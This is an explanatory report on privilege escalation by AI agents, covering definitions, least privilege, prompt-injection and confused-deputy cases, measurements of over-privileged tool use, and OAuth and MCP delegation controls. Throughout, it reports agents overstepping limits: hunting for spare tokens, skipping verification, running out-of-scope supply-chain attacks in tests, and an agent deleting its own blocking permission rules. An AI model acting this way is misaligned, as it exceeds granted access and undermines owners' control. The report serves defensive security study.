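# Preventing privilege escalation by AI agents and automatically responding to detected threats

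## What counts as privilege escalation by an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, an email account or a cloud provider's controls, that it uses to carry out tasks for a person. A privilege is the right to perform a given action on a given resource, such as reading a billing record. The term "privilege escalation" comes from computer security, where it means that a user or program gains or uses rights that nobody assigned to it.

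*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a case from inside the company. Someone asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control of the entire account. A permission classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action before it runs, detected the mismatch and blocked the action. Anthropic reports that in this case and two others, Claude either found a safer path or checked with the user, but doesn't specify which it did here.

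Whether the event was a privilege escalation, as Anthropic calls it, depends on the definition. The people who connected Claude to the cloud account may well have given it the right to assign roles, including the administrator role, in which case the cloud provider would have accepted the command as valid.

### Where an agent's rights come from

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes an agent as a model, a set of tools and a context. The context is a running text that holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and everything that has happened since. The model reads the whole context and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a command, query a service or change a file. The tool's result goes into the context and the model reads everything again, repeating this cycle until it produces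 an answer.

The model only writes text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into a command, runs it and enforces any limits the developer has set. The service that receives the command typically checks a credential (a secret or token that proves which rights the holder has), not the model or the user's wishes.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) points out that agents work on top of systems whose access controls were built for people and ordinary software. Agents therefore usually get these rights in one of two ways. A user can delegate rights to an agent acting on their behalf, or an administrator can give the agent its own identity, much like the service accounts that programs have long used. Either way, the rights are usually fixed when they are issued, and the part of the agent that chooses its actions has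 no information about them.

Agents often have far more access than their task requires. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the code-hosting service, with an older type of token. With this token, the assistant has roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on any repository open to the user. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools on that repository.

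An agent can also have authority that it doesn't hold directly. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as every operation on every resource that it can cause the surrounding system to perform, whether with its own credential or through a tool server it can reach. An agent with no database password still has authority over the database if it can call a tool that has one.

### Least privilege and the ways around it

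Security engineers judge such surplus privileges by a standard that is half a century old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) held that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit damage. A program that can only read billing records, for example, cannot delete them, however badly it goes wrong. They also argued that the principle makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have misused a given privilege and so fewer need an audit.

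The job of ordinary software is fairly stable, but an agent's job changes with each request. *SkillScope* (2026), a paper on add-on instruction packages for agents, compares two requests made of the same package. One user asks for an analysis of a code repository that draws on details of the host machine, and wants the report sent to a configured address, so collecting those details and sending the report are part of the task. Another user wants only a local summary of risky changes, so the same collecting and sending exceed the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers limit permissions to the current task and require explicit authorisation for any increase.

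Computer security distinguishes several ways a user or program can exceed its permissions. In vertical escalation, someone with an ordinary account on a shared Linux machine exploits a bug to gain the administrator's powers. In horizontal escalation, the same person gains access to another ordinary user's files without gaining higher privileges. In collusion, two programs combine their permissions to do what neither could do alone. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two phone apps, one that can read the owner's email credentials and another that can reach the internet. The first can pass the credentials to the second, allowing them to be stolen.

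The remaining type, the confused deputy, matters most for agents. A program becomes a confused deputy when someone with lower rights induces it to use its higher rights. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The operators had also given the compiler the right to write to its home directory so that it could record statistics there, and that directory contained the company's billing file. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had the right to write there and let it overwrite the billing information.

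Nobody had broken in, and the compiler's code had been correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. His remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and permits its holder to write to it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the user did not have.

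An agent is in much the same position as the compiler, except that plain language is enough to misdirect it. Ji and colleagues demonstrated a version of this problem with two agents in a smart home. A search agent from an outside supplier, which had no access to the locks, sent a message asking for the front door to be opened, and the lock agent opened it.

Prompt injection produces the same effect without a second agent. It uses instructions hidden in material an agent reads to redirect the agent from its user's task. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of recent news, and the agent retrieves an attacker's web page containing a hidden instruction to delete the user's files. The attacker has no access to the machine but can exploit the agent's access, because the agent's model reads the user's request and the attacker's page as parts of one text. Conventional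 computers can mark a region of memory as data and block its execution, but Kim and colleagues find no such separation in language models.

Not every instruction that an agent picks up during a task is hostile. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is summarising a software issue, discovers that it depends on another issue, and summarises both. The user would probably be pleased. The paper distinguishes this from an injection by where the new instruction came from and how far it takes the agent from the original task.

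### Two definitions

Security engineers usually define privilege escalation relative to the rights that an agent's owner has assigned to it, where each right allows a specific action on a specific resource. The agent escalates if it gains or uses a right outside that set. To apply this definition, an investigator needs records of what the owner granted and what the agent did.

Ji and colleagues start from the request instead. Let q be the user's query and Θ the set of all actions open to the agents in a system, which covers both tool calls and messages from one agent to another. Within Θ lies T_q, the minimal set of actions required to fulfil q. Carrying out the request takes the system through a series of states S_0, S_1, …, S_n, and in each state S_i every agent a produces a set of actions T_a. The collection of these sets is 𝒯_i. Privilege escalation has occurred if

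∃ S_i, a ∈ A, τ_a ∈ T_a ∈ 𝒯_i : τ_a ∉ T_q

where A is the set of agents. In words: at some point in the run, some agent produced an action that the request did not need. An action here includes its arguments, so reading one file and reading another are two different actions even when the same tool does both.

For example, suppose a user asks the GitHub assistant to summarise the open issues in repository A, and the user's token also covers a private repository B. T_q then consists of listing and reading the issues in A.

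| What the agent does | Assigned by the token? | In T_q? | Escalation by assigned rights? | Escalation by T_q? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the open issues in A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Opens a file in private repository B | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Changes settings in A with an administrator's key it found | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The case in the second row is hard to detect because GitHub would serve the file and record a legitimate read by a legitimate user. The problem is visible only when the read is compared with the request.

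The billing case looks similar. Assigning a read-only billing role belongs to T_q. Assigning the administrator's role is the same kind of command, but its different argument puts it outside T_q, so it was an escalation under Ji and colleagues' definition. If escalation instead means exceeding assigned rights, the answer depends on whether Claude's own credential covered that role, which Anthropic does not say. Ji and colleagues would still have excluded the case from their study. To keep the problem manageable, they assume that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them to, and Anthropic's account mentions no hostile input. Their definition therefore covers more than the threat they designed SEAgent, their rule-based defence, to counter.

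T_q also has a gap if the formula is taken literally. Suppose a user asks for a change he has no right to make, and the agent can make it only with somebody else's key. Using the key is necessary to fulfil the request, so it falls inside T_q, and the formula does not count it as privilege escalation. The assigned-rights definition correctly does. A definition based on what a task requires therefore cannot replace one based on what is permitted.

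At the other extreme, T_q is very strict. Under it, an agent that opens a harmless file it turns out not to need has escalated its privileges, and few security teams would want an alarm for that. It seems more useful to test for escalation against the assigned rights, and to use T_q to test whether the owner assigned too many. If owners could assign exactly the rights each task needs, the two definitions would agree in nearly every case. They disagree in the second row of the table only because the token grants more rights than the task needs.

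Both definitions, as stated, apply to one action at a time, so they can miss harm that arises only from a sequence of actions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for a chain of tool calls that are each authorised but whose combined effect exceeds what anyone meant to authorise. For example, an agent may have permission to read customer files and to post to a public page. If it reads a file and then posts the contents, it breaks no rule that applies only to single calls.

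### Why T_q is rarely known in advance

Ji and colleagues call T_q "oracle-defined" because it is what an all-knowing observer would write down, so real systems have to guess it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user telling an agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The right policy would let the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and would block everything else in the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the request arrived. If the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, the policy has to change, and by then the agent's context contains text from the issue page, which a stranger may have written. Clearing the context would be safe but would lose the work so far.

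The problem is easier with a phone app, because a developer builds it for a fixed purpose and declares the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can check the declaration against the code. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent has only a request in everyday language, often an incomplete one, with no developer's declaration or fixed program to inspect. Tasks also grow as they proceed. The cause of a failing build may turn out to be in a second repository, and the agent then needs access that the original request gave no reason to expect. There may not even be one minimal set of permissions, since two different routes to the same result can each have no unnecessary steps.

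### Prevention, response and two kinds of error

A system that must guess what a task needs will sometimes block a harmless action (a false block) or let a harmful one through (a miss). Both risks affect how much history SEAgent should keep between requests. If it kept everything, a web search followed later by an unrelated request for a photo would look like an attack, and SEAgent would block the photo. If it wiped its record of where information came from but left the agent's context in place, an instruction planted through the web search could take effect at the next request, and SEAgent would be unable to trace it to its source.

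False blocks and misses need separate error rates because harmful actions are rare. In an invented stream of 10,000 tool calls, 10 of them harmful, a check that blocks 1% of harmless calls and misses 10% of harmful ones would produce about 100 false blocks and one miss. Its overall accuracy would be close to 99%, but that figure doesn't show the 100 interruptions or the missed call, which could have deleted a database.

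Prevention acts before the tool call runs, as the classifier did in the billing case. Response begins after a threat is detected, when some of the damage may already be done. It includes containment, which stops an incident from spreading, for example by pausing the agent or cutting its network access, and revocation, which withdraws a credential before it expires. How much a response can achieve depends on what prevention failed to block. An administrator can remove a wrongly assigned role within minutes but can't take back data its holder copied in the meantime.

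In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder noted a difficulty with revoking human users' access. If an owner withdraws access to a file that somebody is using, letting that person finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off immediately may badly disrupt the work. The same choice arises when an agent is halfway through changing a live system, but there is less time to make it.

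## Why do agents exceed the access they were assigned?

Anthropic's account of the billing case mentions no attacker or broken software, so the cause was probably how Claude went about the task. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post about its coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, it may make an honest mistake, an attacker may redirect it through prompt injection, or the underlying model may be misaligned, meaning it pursues a goal of its own. A fifth cause is that whoever set up the agent may have given it more access than its work needed.

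### Overeagerness, mistakes, injection and misalignment

An overeager agent understands what the user wants and tries to help, but does more than the user would approve. Anthropic gives examples adapted from an internal incident log. In one, an agent hit an authentication error during a task. Instead of asking for permission, it began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens, any of which could have belonged to a different task. In another, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips verification. This agent needed no new credential because it could already deploy, but it bypassed a check meant to limit how it used that access.

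Agents make honest mistakes when they misjudge how much an action will affect. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's.

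These two causes are hard to tell apart afterwards. Anthropic attributes one branch deletion to overeagerness but also says the agent misinterpreted an instruction. The difference still matters for prevention, because clear ownership labels would help an agent that is wrong about who owns the job it is deleting, but wouldn't stop one that knows the job belongs to someone else and deletes it anyway.

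Prompt injection can work without adding any tool calls. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL, a defence that fixes the order of an agent's tool calls from the user's request alone, before the agent reads outside material. In one test, a homeowner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. The agent made exactly the calls it had planned, but text planted in the message supplied a different ID, so the attacker got access.

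Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see misaligned models in practice, though it checks every model it releases. This claim is narrow because the definition of misaligned depends on whose goal the agent is pursuing. An agent that deceives people to finish its user's task still counts as overeager, not misaligned.

### Excess rights granted at setup

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists over-broad tokens as the typical precondition for attacks through cloud services and other programming interfaces. The GitHub token in the previous section is an example. People also widen an agent's access gradually as they work. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of its coding agent's permission prompts, and that many set up blanket rules, such as allowing every shell command, to stop the prompts. A narrow permission interrupts their work immediately, while a broad one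 causes no trouble until something goes wrong.

Excess rights determine how much damage the other four causes can do, but they don't make an agent do anything by themselves. For example, an agent that searches for spare tokens is harmless if there are none it can read.

### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) measured how often agents use such surplus rights when nobody is attacking them. Its 544 simulated scenarios covered eight fields, including databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each scenario gave the agent a user's request and six tools, three with ordinary rights and three with greater ones. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six could complete the task alone, so that agents would have no good reason to prefer a stronger tool.

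The agent had up to five turns. An ordinary tool always returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, on the first call and worked if the agent tried again. The stronger tools worked on the first call. None of the errors concerned permissions.

To define an over-privileged choice, let p(t) be the privilege level of tool t, and let U_i(x) be the tools sufficient for task x that the agent has not yet ruled out at step i. Choosing a tool t_h at step i is over-privileged if

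∃ t_ℓ ∈ U_i(x) : p(t_ℓ) < p(t_h)

The researchers counted a scenario if the agent used a stronger tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones. They did not count scenarios in which the agent tried each ordinary tool once and then escalated, even though a second attempt would have succeeded.

The study tested eleven models. The overall rates below average its rates for five types of excess, weighted by the number of scenarios of each type. The other columns give the rates for three of those types: using administrator rights, bypassing a validation or approval step, and affecting more users or resources than the request concerned.

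| Model | All scenarios | Administrator rights | Bypassed checks | Wider scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 83.5% | 87.1% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 72.7% | 74.1% | 28.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 24.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 49.6% | 49.1% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 42.4% | 45.7% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 37.4% | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 27.3% | 19.0% | 18.2% |
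| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 27.3% | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.4% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 12.9% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The agents mostly took shortcuts around restrictions and less often expanded the scope of the task. Rates of exceeding assigned access tended to be highest in infrastructure and media work. Yang and colleagues suggest that powerful commands look like a normal response to failure when an agent is troubleshooting a server.

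Errors strongly influenced whether agents escalated. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool first in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In another example, a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, had to enrol a student in a biology course. When the enrolment service was briefly unavailable, the model's next call forced the entry through an administrative tool that ignores enrolment rules. The model then told the user it had used an administrative override. Anthropic's credential search and skipped check also began with an error.

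The table therefore describes agents whose ordinary tools always fail at first, so it probably overstates the problem for agents whose tools usually work. GPT-5.2's five first-move choices make up less than 1% of the scenarios.

Yang and colleagues then tried to reduce the problem, but ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, did little. One such method cut Ministral-8B's harmfulness score on a separate test from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because enrolling a student is not a harmful request, so the model has nothing to refuse.

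Written instructions helped somewhat more. The researchers told the agents to prefer the tools with the fewest permissions and to retry at the same level before escalating. This lowered the rates, but the effect weakened once the ordinary tools had failed.

Training models to try ordinary tools first worked best. The researchers trained three small Qwen models on 1,994 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on 1,199 further prompts. A model earned 1 point for finishing with ordinary tools alone and 0.3 points for trying all of them before escalating, and it lost 1 point for escalating sooner. The reward also included small adjustments for length and efficiency. Qwen3-8B's escalation rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Qwen3-4B ended at 39.7%, and a version of it that reasons at length before acting ended at 18.9%. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics fell by at most two points,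 and scores on a test of tool use fell by up to 3.3 points.

These gains may be overstated because ordinary tools failed once and then worked in both the practice environment and the test, so a model could do well simply by learning to try again. Real outages can last longer than one call. Even after training, Qwen3-8B made over-privileged choices more often than Kimi K2.5 did without that training. In these scenarios, the owner could have reduced the rate of these choices to zero by withholding the three stronger tools, and every task would still have been possible.

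### Acting on another agent's message

Dividing rights among several agents leaves each with fewer, but one agent can still get another to use rights it lacks. In Ji and colleagues' smart-home case, a search agent got a lock agent to open the front door. The user had installed the search agent from an outside source and could not see its built-in instructions, which told it to ask for the door to be unlocked before each search. The software connecting the agents broadcast the request to all of them. The lock agent was trustworthy and had a legitimate right to open the door, but it did so without confirming that the owner wanted it opened.

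The outside agent need not be malicious. Ji and colleagues got the same result by planting an instruction in web content that a well-behaved search agent retrieved. They also reproduced the attacks on two other multi-agent systems, one of which sends messages directly from agent to agent, so the attacks don't depend on broadcasting. In another example, a user asks a messaging agent to read out a new text, which contains an instruction to remove an app. The messaging agent passes the instruction to the agent that controls the phone's settings, and that agent tries to comply. SEAgent blocks the removal because it records the path from the text message to the settings tool.

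In each case the receiving agent is a confused deputy, acting on a request with no information about its origin. Anthropic describes a similar loss of information in its own coding agent. When the main agent delegates part of a job to a second agent, its instruction takes the place of a user's message, so the work appears fully authorised to the second agent even if the user never asked for it.

Agents can also gain authority from each other without exchanging messages. OpenAI reports that during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, its model GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left publicly accessible.

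### What tests of newer models have found

Results that AISI reported in July 2026 cast doubt on Ji and colleagues' assumption that only hostile input makes agents escalate. AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, defining it as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach a goal. Every model it tested attempted this at least some of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 12.6%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

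Later that month AISI found that agents in its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. It counted 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they exceeded the stated scope of the test without escaping a sandbox. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert.

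In September, AISI published results from testing a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, in a simulation. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block attack activity, were switched off. Some runs ended in a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had requested it and the targets were outside the test's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

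AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked for permission. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian news report, adds that Astra proposed the attack after a summary of earlier failed attempts. This would fit the pattern Yang and colleagues found with failing tools.

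The gap between 29.2% and 6.3% reflects skill as well as willingness, because a model has to be skilled enough to complete an attack. Astra is far more skilled than Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December test in which AISI asked models to break into a well-defended simulated company network, again without safeguards. GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and Sol failed every time. Sol's low rate in the September test may therefore partly reflect attacks it began but could not finish.

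OpenAI, by contrast, says its alignment evaluations show that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket, a software security company, reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra drew 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks in one simulation, against 73 for Sol. However, Astra searched for credentials more often. Its flagged actions included using a service's credential to read Slack messages and changing a deployment script to get past a production safeguard, much like the incidents in Anthropic's log. Both comparisons could be right, since a model may overstep less often across general work and still go further when it gets stuck on a cyber task. OpenAI cautioned in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability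 across settings.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), says the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico links the decision to doubts about whether existing safeguards would be enough for later models. The decision suggests that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but it provides no rate to compare with Astra's.

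### How far this applies to ordinary deployments

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was not at all surprised by AISI's July incident, because the agents had open internet access and no cyber classifiers. His objection also partly applies to the September figures. Customers use Astra with the classifiers on, and most don't ask it to attack anything, so 29.2% is not an estimate of what they should expect. AISI says the main limitation of its results is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, but AISI thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside one.

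Agents can also overstep because they were given false information about a test. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude reached real systems during cyber evaluations run without the usual safeguards. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. Anthropic then searched its transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged, and found no other case as severe. This result offers some reassurance about attacks on outsiders, but little about agents that overstep inside a company's own systems, because they can do that without an internet connection.

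The evidence for smaller oversteps doesn't depend on missing safeguards, because cyber classifiers are designed to detect attacks and probably wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the wrong branch or forcing through a student's enrolment. Irregular, an AI security company, tested agents in conditions closer to those of an ordinary office than AISI's were. It built a network for a fictional company and gave agents based on standard frontier models routine work such as document research and backup maintenance. In some situations, the agents still resorted to offensive cyber behaviour.

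AI companies and their testers routinely remove the safeguards. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* quotes AISI's statement on the July incident, which warns of harm from capable agents that exceed their authorised scope in "an internal research or privileged-access setting". The high rates are directly relevant to such settings. For an ordinary business, the 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks are more relevant. If that rate carried over to real work, a company running 10,000 agent tasks a day would see about six serious oversteps daily.

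## How can credentials and delegation limit what an agent may do?

An agent can only take actions that a service accepts, regardless of why it attempts them. If its credential doesn't cover refunds, the payment service will refuse to issue a refund even when a hidden instruction controls everything the model writes. Anthropic also sees a practical benefit in limiting access, since a company can deploy a read-only database agent far more widely than one that writes to a live system.

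### One request, step by step

Suppose Maya, a finance manager, asks an agent to find last month's unpaid invoices and open a support ticket for each one. The quickest way to set this up is to give the agent a permanent key to Maya's account. The agent could then do everything she can, and the invoice service would record its actions as hers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone who holds such a key can use it, so a service can't tell the intended agent from a hijacked one. InfoQ (2026) traces one $14,000 incident to permanent keys on a cloud server, and another to a credential with unrestricted rights to set up new resources.

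The first step towards a safer setup is to give the agent its own identity. Surapani and colleagues recommend a record of which agent it is, who operates it, whom it works for, which tools it has and how long its rights last. The identity should carry almost no rights. It only proves which agent is making a request, and the company's authorisation server, which issues tokens, then decides what to grant for the task. Someone also has to review the record whenever the agent's tools change, because an agent approved to read a calendar becomes more powerful as soon as an administrator connects it to email, even though its code stays the same.

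Next, the agent's harness asks for a token. Most services use OAuth, a family of standards that lets people give a program limited access without sharing their password. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define an extension for programs that act on someone's behalf, also known as RFC 8693. The harness sends the authorisation server one token that represents Maya and another that represents the agent. It also names the service it wants to use and the scopes it needs, which are named permissions such as `invoices:read`. Maya's token may contain a field listing who can act for her, and the server can use this to accept or refuse the request. If it accepts, it issues a new token with contents like these:

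| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | Maya | Identifies the user whose rights the agent is using |
| `act` | Invoice agent | Identifies who is acting for her |
| `aud` | Invoice service | Identifies the service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | `invoices:read` | Limits what the agent can do there |
| `exp` | Ten minutes from now | Ends the token's life |

The harness gets a second token for the ticket service. A single token for both services could grant more access than it appears to, because a request for several scopes at several services covers every scope at every service. If the scopes were simply "read" and "create", the shared token would also let the agent create invoices.

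Finally, the invoice service checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and meant for it, and that the scope covers the request. A short lifetime limits how long a thief could use a stolen token. Jones and colleagues don't specify a lifetime, but the tokens in their examples last between a minute and an hour. The exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so the agent's token may keep working until it expires, even if Maya's is withdrawn.

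Jones and colleagues call this arrangement delegation. Their standard also allows impersonation, where the token identifies only Maya, so the service can't distinguish the agent from her. Delegation is better for agents because the service's records can separate the agent's actions from Maya's.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tool servers. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) contains the protocol's authorization rules dated 28 July 2026. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, described these rules as current in September.

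An agent's first request to a protected tool server carries no token. The server refuses the request and should reply with the scopes it requires. The client, the part of the harness that handles the protocol, then finds the right authorisation server and opens a browser window for the user to approve access. The client receives a token and attaches it to every later request.

The client must name the tool server when it requests a token, and the tool server must reject tokens meant for any other service. Otherwise, someone with a token for a minor service could use it to access an important one. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a tool server from forwarding the token it received. If an invoice server needs to query a bank, it must obtain a separate token for the bank.

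These rules have gaps. Authorisation is optional, and tool servers that exchange text directly with a program on the same machine should take their credentials from the surrounding environment instead. The overeager agent in Anthropic's incident log also searched the environment for spare tokens. If a remote server doesn't specify the scopes for a request, the client should ask for every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only basic permissions, but nothing guarantees that it does.

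A token's rights can also grow during a session. When a request needs a scope that the token lacks, the client should ask for a new token that combines the missing scope with all those it requested before, so that the agent doesn't lose access it still needs. But the procedure has no step that removes a scope once the agent has finished with it. If Maya approves one refund at noon, the agent's afternoon token may still cover refunds when the only work left is reading invoices.

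### Passing rights to a sub-agent

If the main agent hands the invoice search to a sub-agent, token exchange can record this by naming the sub-agent as the current actor and the main agent as an earlier one. However, the standard by Jones and colleagues requires services to ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. In the smart-home case, a token could have shown that the request to open the door began with the search agent, but a lock that followed the standard couldn't have refused it for that reason.

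*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that recording who passed on a right doesn't reduce the right. Services also lack a common format for the record. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one that separates the user, the acting agent and the registered software. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to preserve and check the chain of actors. Both documents are drafts, so companies that connect agents from different suppliers may still need private conventions.

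A separate rule has to do the narrowing. An agent should receive only the rights that appear in all of four sets:

E = U ∩ C ∩ T ∩ P

Here U is the user's rights, C is the agent's ceiling (the most rights it may ever have), T is the rights the task needs, and P is the parent agent's rights. The main agent has no parent, so its calculation omits P. The table shows the calculation for Maya's request.

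| Permission | Maya | Main agent's ceiling | Task | Main agent receives | Sub-agent's ceiling | Requested for sub-agent | Sub-agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `invoices:read` | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| `tickets:create` | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** | Yes | No | **No** |
| `invoices:edit` | Yes | Yes | No | **No** | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| `refunds:issue` | Yes | No | No | **No** | No | No | **No** |
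| `deployments:read` | No | Yes | No | **No** | No | No | **No** |

The sub-agent can't create tickets because it only has to search. The `invoices:edit` row shows why the rule includes the parent's rights, P. If text hidden in an invoice led the main agent to request editing rights for the sub-agent, a rule without P would grant them, because Maya has those rights and the sub-agent's ceiling allows them. The sub-agent would then have a right that its parent never had.

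The intersection only guarantees that a sub-agent gets no more rights than its parent. If the main agent had also requested `tickets:create`, the two would have had identical rights. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) therefore calls for giving the sub-agent a strict subset of its parent's rights, covering only the resources the subtask requires. It also suggests "meta-permissions" that limit which rights an agent may pass on, because an agent that can use a right properly may still be a poor judge of which other agents to trust with it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends checking authority again at every privileged action, especially after a handoff or delay, and never treating another agent's message as proof of permission.

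Muruaga gives a more detailed version of the rule, which software outside the model calculates. A scope S = (R, A, D, X) contains the permitted resources, actions and classes of data, plus a list X of actions that an agent may not combine, such as reading confidential files and sending external email. When an agent with scope S₁ delegates to an agent whose role has scope S₂, the result is

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

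Each delegation in the chain can narrow permissions but not widen them, and prohibitions added at one step apply to all later steps. Separate lists of resources and actions could let an agent that only needs to read invoices also create them, so Muruaga adds an optional map that ties each action to particular resources.

Each chain of agents also has a damage budget. The company gives every resource r a rating, blast(r), between 0 and 1, and an agent can reach r only if

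blast(r) ≤ β_max − β_consumed

where β_max is the budget and β_consumed is the amount already used. With a budget of 0.5 and 0.3 used, a sub-agent can reach only resources rated 0.2 or lower. Muruaga proves that a sub-agent can never reach more than its parent, as long as it inherits the parent's spending and doesn't start afresh. The proof compares each agent with its own parent, so by itself it doesn't limit what several sub-agents could do between them.

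Software can only calculate an intersection if it can compare the scopes. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that this requires an agreed ordering, which differs from field to field, and that limiting resources is easier than limiting actions. For example, checking whether one folder is inside another is easier than checking whether one supplier's "billing manager" role includes another's `invoices:edit` permission.

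*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes tokens that use cryptography to stop later agents from expanding the original scope. But someone has to choose that scope, and a model may have done so. If the scope was too broad, the cryptography enforces a limit that still allows too much access.

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains a model to make this choice. In one example, a main agent had to decide whether satellite images, survey data and legal papers justified a reported boundary change, and it divided the analysis among sub-agents. The trained model gave the sub-agents fewer tools and files than the original model did, and the task still succeeded. One example can't show how often narrower access would leave out something the task needs.

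### Controls against escalation itself

An agent can escape the intersection rule if it can edit its own ceiling or create a new identity without one. *Claude Code's Helpful Escalation of Privileges*, a personal blog post, describes such a case. The user's settings barred Claude from sending code to a shared repository. Frustrated, the user asked how to change the settings, or for a command that would give Claude full permission. Claude instead removed the two blocking rules itself, sent the code for both of the user's projects and offered to restore the settings afterwards. The user had arguably invited this, but the limit was weak because Claude could edit the file that set it.

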